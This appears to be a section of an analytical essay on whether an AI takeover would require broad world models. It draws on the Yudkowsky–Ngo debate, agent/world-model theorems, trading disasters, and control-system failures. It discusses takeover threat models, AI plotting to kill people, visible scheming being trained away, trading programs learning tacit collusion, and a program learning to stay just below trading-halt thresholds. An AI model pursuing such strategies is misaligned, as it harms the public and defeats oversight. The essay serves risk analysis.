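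Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorising patterns and general intelligence. To memorise more and more patterns, a system has to represent them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds up a world model. So Ngo, like Yudkowsky, expected deep learning to produce broad knowledge eventually, but they disagreed about how suddenly this would happen and how much useful work AI could do first.

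Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, summed up Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", in which an AI system that gets close enough to the edge is bound to keep improving until the result is catastrophic. Yudkowsky largely agreed that this would happen if nobody had found a way to keep the system under control. He thought the edge was probably not far above human ability and might be below it.

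The main evidence for the pit is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Tallinn said that evolution slightly adjusted some brains that were good at finding bananas, and the next thing there were rovers on Mars. Ngo replied that a major change in how the brains reason seems unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and had little time to diverge. He thought that chimpanzees lacked a culture in which knowledge builds up, so evolution had never favoured using their intelligence to develop technology. On this view, AI systems wouldn't get the same sudden gain from culture later, because they learn from human culture from the beginning.

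Tallinn accepted most of the evolutionary argument but was puzzled that humans had stayed at the edge of the pit for at least ten thousand generations. He also noted that AI took decades to go from weak to superhuman at board games. Yudkowsky called this the best argument for a relatively slow transition. Neither point settles the matter, and a single evolutionary example can't show much about what happens when engineers choose the training data.

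In a side remark, Yudkowsky considered building a superhuman engineer that was worse than a chimpanzee at predicting how others would react to its actions, as a possible part of a larger safety plan. He said that such a system would by default plot openly to kill people, because it would have no idea that they might see the plot and respond. This supports the premise about prediction, since the engineer's ignorance of how people would react would give them a chance to stop it. Yudkowsky was still pessimistic because he expected developers to train away the visible plotting and carry on.

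Later models don't fit neatly on either side. Bengio and colleagues write that narrow systems can be more capable in their own domains than powerful general ones. Yet the leading developers build general models, because learning systems benefit greatly from training on many tasks and kinds of knowledge. By early 2025, AI could beat the vast majority of people at programming competitions. Much of the progress in programming had come from general language models, which had far more breadth than the game-playing programs in Ngo's examples.

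However, they got that breadth largely from their training data, and it isn't clear that the difficulty of programming required it. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to keep a system narrow, because what a system learns about a domain depends on how it is trained. In Yudkowsky's example, a program that learns Go by playing against itself has no need to represent a human player's thoughts, but one that has to predict the moves in games between people may need to represent what each player thinks the other is planning. Carlsmith makes the same point about language models, arguing that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit what it knows about its own situation.

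This exchange does not refute any of the three premises, because a system that developed general reasoning would have the broad knowledge that the argument requires. It does make it less certain that a system with a narrow task will stay narrow. The evidence is fairly reassuring for problems that have clear rules and are easy to practice, such as board games, but much less reassuring for open-ended work like programming or scientific research, where developers have good reasons to start from a general model.

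A narrow system might also produce a general one. Bengio and colleagues warn that a narrow AI might work out how to build improved versions of itself. An agent specialised in AI research would be the obvious candidate to do this. According to the argument, its successor would need broad world knowledge to take over, but the original agent might not need that knowledge to build the successor.

### Whether a general system would be good enough

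Some sceptics accept that takeover requires broad knowledge but doubt that even a general system would be good enough at everything it needed to do. One of them, a computational physicist, compares a general system to the winner of an Olympic triathlon, who is rarely the world's best swimmer, cyclist or runner and would lose to a relay team of the best in each sport. He likewise expects specialised AI systems to beat a general one at each task. He also thinks that developers will fix the flaws that affect an AI's job and leave many of the others. Since no AI's job will be to conquer the world, flaws that would hinder a takeover may remain.

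How strong this objection is depends on whether the abilities go together. Take the five kinds of task on Carlsmith's list, and suppose that a takeover requires a system to outperform 99.9 percent of its rivals at each of them. If the abilities were independent, the chance that a randomly chosen system met the standard would be

0.001⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵

or one in a quadrillion. If a single underlying factor determined all five, the chance would be one in a thousand. Neither number is a forecast, since developers don't choose systems at random, but the gap between them shows how much depends on the correlation.

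In general-purpose AI, different abilities seem to be highly correlated. GPT-4 was better than its 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, at almost everything either could do. Companies also have reasons to train AI in abilities that would be useful in a takeover. An AI that could run a multinational corporation would have to plan strategically, persuade people, protect its computers and manage large organisations. Developers are therefore less likely to leave flaws in those areas.

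A better argument for the sceptic is that a system can take over only if it is better than everyone who opposes it, and its opponents would have specialised AI systems of their own. If specialised systems stay well ahead of general ones at hacking, for example, a general system would struggle to break into a network they were defending. Specialised systems would help defenders less against an attack such as a new biological virus, where the main problem is the time it takes to test and manufacture a vaccine.

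Specialisation probably helps less in strategy and persuasion than in chess, because strategy and persuasion use information from many other domains. A general system is therefore more likely to excel at them than a narrow one that lacks broad world knowledge.

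## What theorems prove about agents and world models

So far, the premise that a system must predict people to overcome them has rested on examples such as chess programs and frozen bank accounts. Since 2024, several researchers have published proofs of the more general claim that an agent can't be good at enough different things without containing a model of its environment. If the proofs apply to takeover, then takeover mathematically requires prediction.

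The best-known earlier attempt to prove that agents need world models is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. It proves that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible follows a fixed rule instead of acting at random. Conant and Ashby count this rule as a model, even if it prescribes the same action in every situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this result is much weaker than what people often take the theorem to mean, which is that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system.

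The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal description of its surroundings. Many later agents seemed to support his view, because they learned a wide range of tasks without any component built to make predictions. But a system can contain a model that nobody designed into it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a language model that learned only to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered the representation, the predicted moves changed to match.

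### How choices reveal predictions

Richens and colleagues start with an environment that has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with some fixed probability P, which a world model estimates. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.

Each goal consists of up to n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The failure rate d is measured relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 percent of the time.

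The proof works by giving the agent goals with two incompatible alternatives and watching which one it picks. Suppose a robot is near a door that opens on some fraction of pushes. A researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

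The robot has to choose a button before it starts pushing. If the door opens on 30 percent of pushes, it has about a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. The best possible robot therefore presses red when k is 2 and blue when k is 3. By trying each value of k and finding where the robot switches from red to blue, the researcher can estimate that P is about 0.3 without seeing the door.

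A robot with d = 0.1 can press the worse button only if that button's chance of success is at least 90 percent of the better one's. When k is 2, the chances are 38 and 62 percent, so even this robot has to press red.

More pushes give a more precise estimate. Theorem 1 states that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for going to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the button counts as another. For P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the theorem gives these limits:

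| Sub-goals (n) | Pushes | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 |

With 11 sub-goals, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74, a range too wide to be much use, but with 1,001 the agent's choices reveal the probability to within about two percentage points. The theorem applies to any agent this competent, however its developers built or trained it.

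An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. An agent with d = 0.9 and goals of 901 sub-goals is guaranteed the same model accuracy as one with d = 0.1 and goals of 101 sub-goals. The agent doesn't have to be good at every conceivable goal, because the proof uses only about n goals for each probability.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event with probability 0.001, the possible error at 1,001 sub-goals is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. This matters for takeover because people sometimes defeat a plan by doing something very unusual.

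Theorem 2 covers agents that seek only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can act perfectly even if an observer can't use its choices to narrow down the probabilities of those outcomes. If the robot only has to open the door with its next action, it needs to pick the action most likely to work but doesn't need to predict how likely that is. If every action has the same effect, any choice is the best one, whether the door opens on 1 percent of attempts or 99 percent.

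### Recovering a model from a simple agent

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A full model of it is a table of 2,000 probabilities, although at most five outcomes were possible for each combination of state and action. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. They then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone, using a simplified version of the method in the proof. The mean errors were:

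| Steps of experience | Goal length up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents didn't meet the conditions of Theorem 1, which requires an agent to keep its failure rate within a set limit on every goal. They failed completely on some goals at every length tested. The method still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average.

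Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience, and longer goals can't reveal information that an agent never had. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each combination of state and action 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts gives a standard error of 0.04.

This experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a model, but it does little to show that every competent agent has one, because the researchers built these agents around an explicit predictive model. For agents built without one, the claim depends on the proof.

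### Weaker assumptions

Real agents rarely see everything, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that can choose at random, the result requires a failure rate below one half. At one half or above, the robot could toss a coin to choose between the buttons. One of the two alternatives always happens, so it would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Below one half, the result holds but is less precise. With 101 sub-goals, P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from about 0.07 to 0.12.

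The result for agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can achieve these goals by choosing the right button and then wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough, so it needs only to predict which alternative is more likely. The result depends on defining the goals by what really happens. If they were defined only by what the agent observes, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could achieve them perfectly without any information about the environment. Cifuentes says the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

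He also showed that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot might have to choose between making the door open once and having it stay shut several times in a row. If P is 0.3, the best possible robot prefers three failures in a row, which have a 34 percent chance, to one opening, but it prefers one opening to four failures in a row, which have a 24 percent chance. From those two choices alone, an observer can infer that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

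*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only a low failure rate on average, a more realistic condition. Its guarantee is weaker because the possible error always stays above the average failure rate, whereas in Theorem 1 it shrinks toward zero as the goals get longer.

### Accuracy without breadth

The word "general" in the title of Richens and colleagues' paper refers to the range of goals that an agent can achieve within one environment, and that environment could be very small. The theorem doesn't require knowledge that is useful across many environments, although Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the "world" in "world model" suggests such knowledge. For example, a program that could bring about any position on a Go board would be general in the theorem's sense, but would only need to contain an accurate model of Go.

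Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish between things when the difference doesn't affect whether it achieves its goals. A competent trading agent may need an accurate model of prices and orders, but it doesn't follow that it needs a model of the police.

If the police can affect prices, for example by arresting the head of a bank, then prices and orders alone do not determine what is likely to happen next. They therefore do not form an environment of the kind the theorem describes. To apply the theorem, someone would have to add the police to the environment and show that the agent was still competent at a range of goals there, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

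Such an agent may still contain enough information to do a lot of damage within its own domain. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can use an accurate model to plan for any well-defined objective in the same environment, including ones it never trained on. An agent that can bring a power grid into many different states on request can probably cause a blackout.

### Agents with one goal

The theorem also assumes that people can give the agent many different goals. Many narrow agents have only one goal, such as making money, and so does the paperclip maximiser in the usual story about superintelligence.

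Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment if it pursues one fixed goal perfectly. They assume that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand and that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Its behaviour is then a list with one action for each state. In an environment the size of the one in the experiment, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, such lists. Each is equally likely to be the best one, so finding out which one is best provides

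20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits

of information. A full model has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is a tiny part of it. An agent with one goal can therefore be perfect even if its behaviour reveals very little about its environment.

This limits only what someone can infer from the behaviour, and the agent may contain much more. AlphaZero's only goal is to win, but it has a complete model of its game. Complicated environments also give a practical reason to expect a model. An agent with a list of the right action for every situation would not need to predict anything, but nobody could write that list for chess, let alone politics.

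An agent trying to take over would probably need to pursue many sub-goals, even if it had only one ultimate goal. It might need money this week, a new data centre next month and a way to discredit an investigator after that. If it could pursue any sub-goal it needed to, it would be much closer to the agents in Theorem 1. That seems plausible, but it is an additional assumption about how such an agent would work.

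### Opponents who change the environment

Theorem 1 assumes that the probabilities stay the same, but people resisting a takeover would try to change them by resetting passwords, moving troops and passing emergency laws. An agent's accurate model might become useless within days.

To cope with changes like these, an agent needs a causal model, which includes information about what influences what. A barometer falls before a storm, and an agent can plan well for years without information about whether one causes the other. But if someone breaks the barometer, the agent has to predict that storms will continue. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal in a fixed environment without this information, but needs it to adapt when the environment changes.

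Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have an approximate causal model if it keeps performing well after a large enough set of changes to its environment, and an exact one if it always makes the best decision. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The result holds even if someone tells the agent exactly what has changed, so it also covers the harder case in which opponents keep their changes secret.

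This theorem comes closer than the others to requiring broad world knowledge. The causal model must include everything that influences how well the agent achieves its objective, even things the agent never observes. If the objective is to stay in power, the model must include soldiers, judges and engineers.

But the theorem applies only to agents that perform well after every possible change of a certain kind to every part of their environment. A system seizing power would need to do far less, because it would only have to deal with what its opponents actually did. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handled fewer changes would still need some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

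Their proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis that someone scores as right or wrong. Seizing power would affect the environment, so the proof doesn't cover it. This restriction may not matter much, since they used it mainly to simplify the proof and expected to be able to remove it. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that the agent's decisions influence the outcome by changing the environment.

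### How much of the takeover argument this supports

These theorems support the premise about prediction. If a takeover requires an agent to achieve many different goals through long sequences of steps, it also requires accurate predictions about whatever those steps involve. Brooks's robots, which only sense and react, could not carry out such a takeover unless they had acquired a world model.

The theorems don't show that the predictions have to be about people and institutions. That conclusion depends on the premise that resistance to a takeover would come from many domains, which is a claim about how people would behave. If the premise is true, an agent that could reliably overcome the resistance would need accurate information about all those domains. If a takeover could succeed inside one domain, the theorems would imply that the agent needs an accurate model only of that domain.

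The theorems also allow for two exceptions to the premise about prediction: overwhelming force and mass trial and error. A system that could win with a single action would resemble the agents in Theorem 2, which need no estimates of probability. A system that tried everything and almost always failed would have a failure rate d close to 1. With d = 0.999, P = 0.5 and 1,001 sub-goals, the error bound is 0.71, which guarantees nothing about what the system contains.

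Another gap is that Theorem 1 covers only environments where nothing is irreversible. The agent can always return to the door and push again, but a system that people have switched off can't try another plan, and killing an opponent can't be undone. Prediction probably matters more when a mistake is final. Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death may have made it matter more for animals, which often had to get a new task right the first time. But their proof relies on repeated attempts, so it doesn't apply to a world where some mistakes are permanent.

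The theorems may be a reason to doubt that any AI system could take over, although taking power would not require predicting politics accurately years in advance. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to do a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the real world. If nobody can learn such a model of some domain, no agent can be reliable at long plans there. Politics may well be such a domain, since experts are often wrong about elections and wars. But a system trying to take power could revise its plan after every step, and it would only have to predict better than its opponents, who would find politics just as hard to predict.

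## Trading systems

Trading programs are narrow agents that control large sums of money, and few of them contain any information beyond prices and orders. Such programs caused disasters in 2010 and 2012, each in less than an hour. Regulators later reconstructed both disasters in detail, which makes them good evidence about what a narrow agent can do with delegated power.

### How a program trades

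An exchange keeps an order book, which lists how much traders are willing to buy or sell at each price. A trading program receives each change to the book, calculates what it should hold, and sends orders. When the exchange fills an order, the program updates its record of what it holds and starts again. The calculation can be very simple. Some programs try to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it. Others only carry out a decision that a person has made, such as selling a billion dollars of shares in small pieces so that the price doesn't fall too far.

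Trading programs compete on speed because exchanges usually fill the best-priced order first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest one. A faster program can also buy from slower traders before they raise their prices in response to news. High-frequency traders, which make huge numbers of very short-lived trades, compete over fractions of a second.

Trading programs act so quickly that they can make thousands of bad trades before anyone notices a mistake. The mistake can also spread to other firms, because their programs detect only that the price has fallen, not whether the seller had a good reason to sell. If many of these programs follow similar rules, they all sell. For example, a stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a set level, so one fall can trigger sales that cause another.

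### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American futures and stock markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analyses four days of trading records from the futures market where the crash began. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the paper.

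The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already volatile and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

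That rule works well if high volume means many willing buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program tries to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume then triples because traders are hurrying to resell what they just bought, the program tries to sell 5,400, although no new buyers want them.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the first contracts, but they do not normally hold large positions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, or 8 percent of the planned sale. Other traders bought E-minis while selling the matching shares and funds, which spread the price fall to the stock market.

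By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, several traders then sold a combined 1,100 contracts, and the price fell by 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in roughly half a second.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was set to act when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price by more than six points. Traders could add, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then held an auction to set a new price. The E-mini stopped falling and rose by more than 40 points.

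Trading in individual shares did not stop, and some prices kept falling as stop-loss orders met very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08, 36 minutes after the program started, the E-mini had almost returned to its earlier price and most securities had recovered. According to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), share indexes were down about 9 percent at the lowest point and 3 percent at the close.

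Nanex, a company that sells market data, disputed the blame placed on the mutual fund's program, arguing that it never sent orders designed to trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite another study, which found that about half of the program's orders were designed to do so. They also found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. In a 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. If so, inspecting each trader's program for faults beforehand might not have revealed the danger, which came from the combination of ordinary programs and one very large seller.

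### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a mistake in updating this program cost the firm more than $460 million.

SMARS still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded so that it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange service for small investors. The new code reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked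 the work.

When the service opened on August 1, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. The trades involved 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares.

Knight could have prevented this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight ended up with unintended long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of $3.15 billion. At the average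 pace these positions grew, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so SMARS kept trading while staff looked for the cause.

Knight's average loss was

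$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

or about twice the invented rate in the earlier damage-rate model. Some of the loss probably came later, when Knight got rid of the positions, so the true rate during those 45 minutes may have been lower. At $10.2 million a minute, reaching the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe would take almost two years, and Knight would have run out of money long before then.

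When Knight stopped sending orders, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions that it had to close. Its trades had moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 percent, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones. Those who got better prices gained part of the money Knight lost, and Knight did not recover it. Knight's parent company merged with a competitor the following year, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

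In both disasters, the programs followed rules that people had written and used no machine learning. Neither program could predict how its orders would affect the market, and Power Peg could not detect when it had finished its task.

### Programs that learn to collude

Some newer programs use reinforcement learning, in which they learn a strategy by trial and error from the rewards they receive. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether such programs would learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. The question matters in practice because the SEC has already approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning.

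Traders who know something that others don't can make more money together by holding back. Suppose that two traders know an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and that each unit they buy raises the price by $1. Using the paper's formulas for competition and for a cartel, and holding this price rule fixed, the profits are:

| | Units bought by A | Units bought by B | A's profit | B's profit |
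|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | $16 | $16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | $18 | $18 |
| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Both do better when both hold back, but each could earn more in a single round by buying more while the other held back. Human traders usually need to communicate to keep such an arrangement going.

In the simulated market, two learning programs trade a new asset in every round, and both know its true value in advance. Other traders place random orders, and some investors buy or sell based only on the price. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the random traders, but cannot tell who placed which orders.

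Each program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each order size will be in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the present asset's value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries. After each round, the program changes one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

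The program usually chooses the order size with the highest estimate, but sometimes chooses one at random, less often as it learns. It has no information about who else is trading or how the market maker sets prices.

The programs learned to earn profits above the competitive level in a wide range of market conditions. When there was little random trading, they placed small orders if prices had moved only moderately in the last round. After a large price move, which usually meant that someone had traded heavily, both programs traded heavily. The threat of these less profitable rounds made it costly for either program to trade heavily while the other placed small orders, although neither had a concept of a threat.

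When there was a lot of random trading, prices revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still held back because of a flaw in how they learned. If a large order loses a lot of money through bad luck, the program greatly underestimates how profitable that order size is and rarely tries it again, so the error remains. If good luck makes a large order look too profitable, the program keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. Over time, both programs abandon large orders. Dou and colleagues call the first kind of collusion "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both kinds made prices less accurate and trading more difficult for others.

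Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement and so requires intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning of the word. Other investors are worse off whatever the behaviour is called, but the distinction matters in court because competition law mostly requires evidence of communication or shared intent.

A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold in a real market. No real trader knows an asset's value perfectly, and real markets change while a program is learning. The main experiments had only two learning programs, and adding more reduced the collusion. The programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy, which at one round a second without a break would take between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years.

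Dou and colleagues, who call the experiments a proof of concept, reply that firms commonly train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. That would solve the problem of time, but programs from rival firms would have trained separately, and it isn't clear that they would limit their trading when they first faced each other. The flaw in learning might carry over to real markets more easily, because it comes from random trading and doesn't depend on a particular opponent.

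The experiments support the earlier suggestion that narrow systems could learn by trial and error to cooperate in a market. The systems needed no broad world knowledge and very little computing power. A cluster with 400 processor cores could run a thousand simulations in up to six hours. The harm was modest, since the systems took extra profit from other traders but did not cause a crash.

### Whether a market failure could become an economic catastrophe

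A fall in share prices damages the wider economy when it leaves banks and companies unable to pay what they owe, which is much more likely if investors have borrowed heavily.

Suppose a fund uses $10 billion of its own money and $90 billion of borrowed money to buy $100 billion of shares. If prices fall by 5 percent, the shares are worth $95 billion and the fund has only $5 billion of its own left. If its lenders let it hold no more than $10 of shares for each dollar of its own money, it has to sell $45 billion of shares. Those sales push prices down further, which may force other funds to sell. Once prices have fallen by more than 10 percent, the fund can't repay everything it borrowed, so its banks lose money too. Banks with large losses lend less, and even businesses that own no shares may be unable to pay their staff.

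During the flash crash, this fund would have been down about $9 billion at the lowest point but only $3 billion by the close. Its lenders would have had only minutes to force it to sell near the bottom. How long prices stay low therefore matters more than how long the faulty program keeps running.

Prices recovered quickly in 2010 because nothing had happened to the companies. If a malfunction makes shares in sound companies cheap, anyone with cash has a reason to buy them. The financial crisis of 2008 lasted much longer because many home loans were worth less than banks had assumed, and no pause in trading could have changed that.

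Prices can stay low without bad news if the usual buyers are forced to sell. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as bond prices fell, which made prices fall further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying about £19 billion of bonds. A trading program that caused a large enough fall could start the same process, although no program had malfunctioned in this case.

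AI could make financial crises more likely by leading many firms to hold the same assets and sell them at the same time. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading might produce such correlated behaviour and amplify shocks. It also raised the possibility that a trading model would learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Real crises are too rare for a program to learn this from experience alone, but designers could train it on many simulated ones.

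Safeguards address different parts of the problem. A trading halt gives buyers time to return, as it did for the E-mini, but halting one market can leave connected ones exposed. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Exchanges can also cancel trades, but in 2010 they cancelled only those made at extreme prices, so someone who sold at half the earlier price had no remedy.

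Limits that block orders before they reach the exchange work better against a malfunction like Knight's. The SEC adopted a rule in 2010 requiring such limits, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. But Knight's controls already had the gaps that made the disaster possible in October 2011, when the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem without reviewing its other controls. The rule applies to a broker's orders whatever program produces them, so it also covers systems far too small for a compute cap to cover. It can't prevent a crash in which thousands of firms sell at once while each stays within its own limits.

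Central banks are the strongest protection against that kind of crash, because they can lend to solvent banks and buy assets when nobody else will. They can't undo the losses on bad loans, and they may act too late if banks are already weak. To cause $10 trillion of damage, a trading failure would probably have to hit a financial system already close to a crisis, and the authorities would have to respond badly.

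A trading program could learn to stay just below the level that triggers a trading halt, because halts affect the price data it receives. It would find it much harder to resist a central bank or a court, because its model of the market would not include them.

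## Control of infrastructure and machines

Like trading programs, the programs that control aircraft, power grids and factories read a few numbers, apply a rule and act without human approval. The main difference is that they move physical things, so a mistake can kill people directly, and a plane crash cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel bad trades.

### Control loops

In a control loop, a sensor measures something, a rule turns the measurement into a decision, and an actuator carries out the decision. The sensor then measures the result and the loop starts again. In a heating system, the sensor is a thermometer, the rule is that the boiler should go on below 19°C and off above 21°C, and the actuator is the switch that controls the boiler.

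A controller's power depends on what its actuator moves, not on how much information the controller contains. A rule as simple as the boiler's could open a dam's gates whenever the water reached a certain height, without any information about the town downstream. The engineers who chose the height had to think about the town, and their rule works as long as conditions stay close to the ones they had in mind.

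Power lines depend on a similar device, the impedance relay. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) calls it the most common protective device for transmission lines. During a short circuit, the voltage on a line drops and the current rises. The relay divides one by the other,

Z = V / I

and disconnects the line if Z stays below a set value for long enough. Suppose that the value is 100 ohms. With invented figures, the relay works like this:

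| Condition of the line | Voltage (V) | Current (I) | Z | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200,000 volts | 1,000 amps | 200 ohms | none |
| Short circuit | 100,000 volts | 10,000 amps | 10 ohms | disconnects |
| Overloaded but undamaged | 180,000 volts | 2,000 amps | 90 ohms | disconnects |

The relay can't distinguish a heavily overloaded line from a distant short circuit, because it measures a low impedance (Z) in both cases. Disconnecting an overloaded line moves its power onto other lines, which may then overload too.

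### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the pilot James Albright, these engines would have made the plane unstable in some rare flight conditions, and Boeing added a system called MCAS to counter this. MCAS used a sensor that measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift. When the reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

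The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In an example with invented figures, MCAS acts when the reading is above 14 degrees, and a faulty sensor reads 20 degrees too high. At a true angle of 5 degrees the reading is 25, so MCAS pushes the nose down. At a true angle of 0 the reading is still 20, so MCAS pushes again. The reading won't fall below 14 until the true angle is below −6 degrees, and by then the plane is heading for the ground. A working sensor would show that the nose was already low enough.

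On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta (AP, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019), killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a sensor was misaligned, and they also blamed poor training and reporting and weak oversight of the plane's certification (Bellamy, 2019).

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The nose had pitched down four times without a command from the crew. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that investigators again traced the loss of control to a false reading from a single sensor, and concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training.

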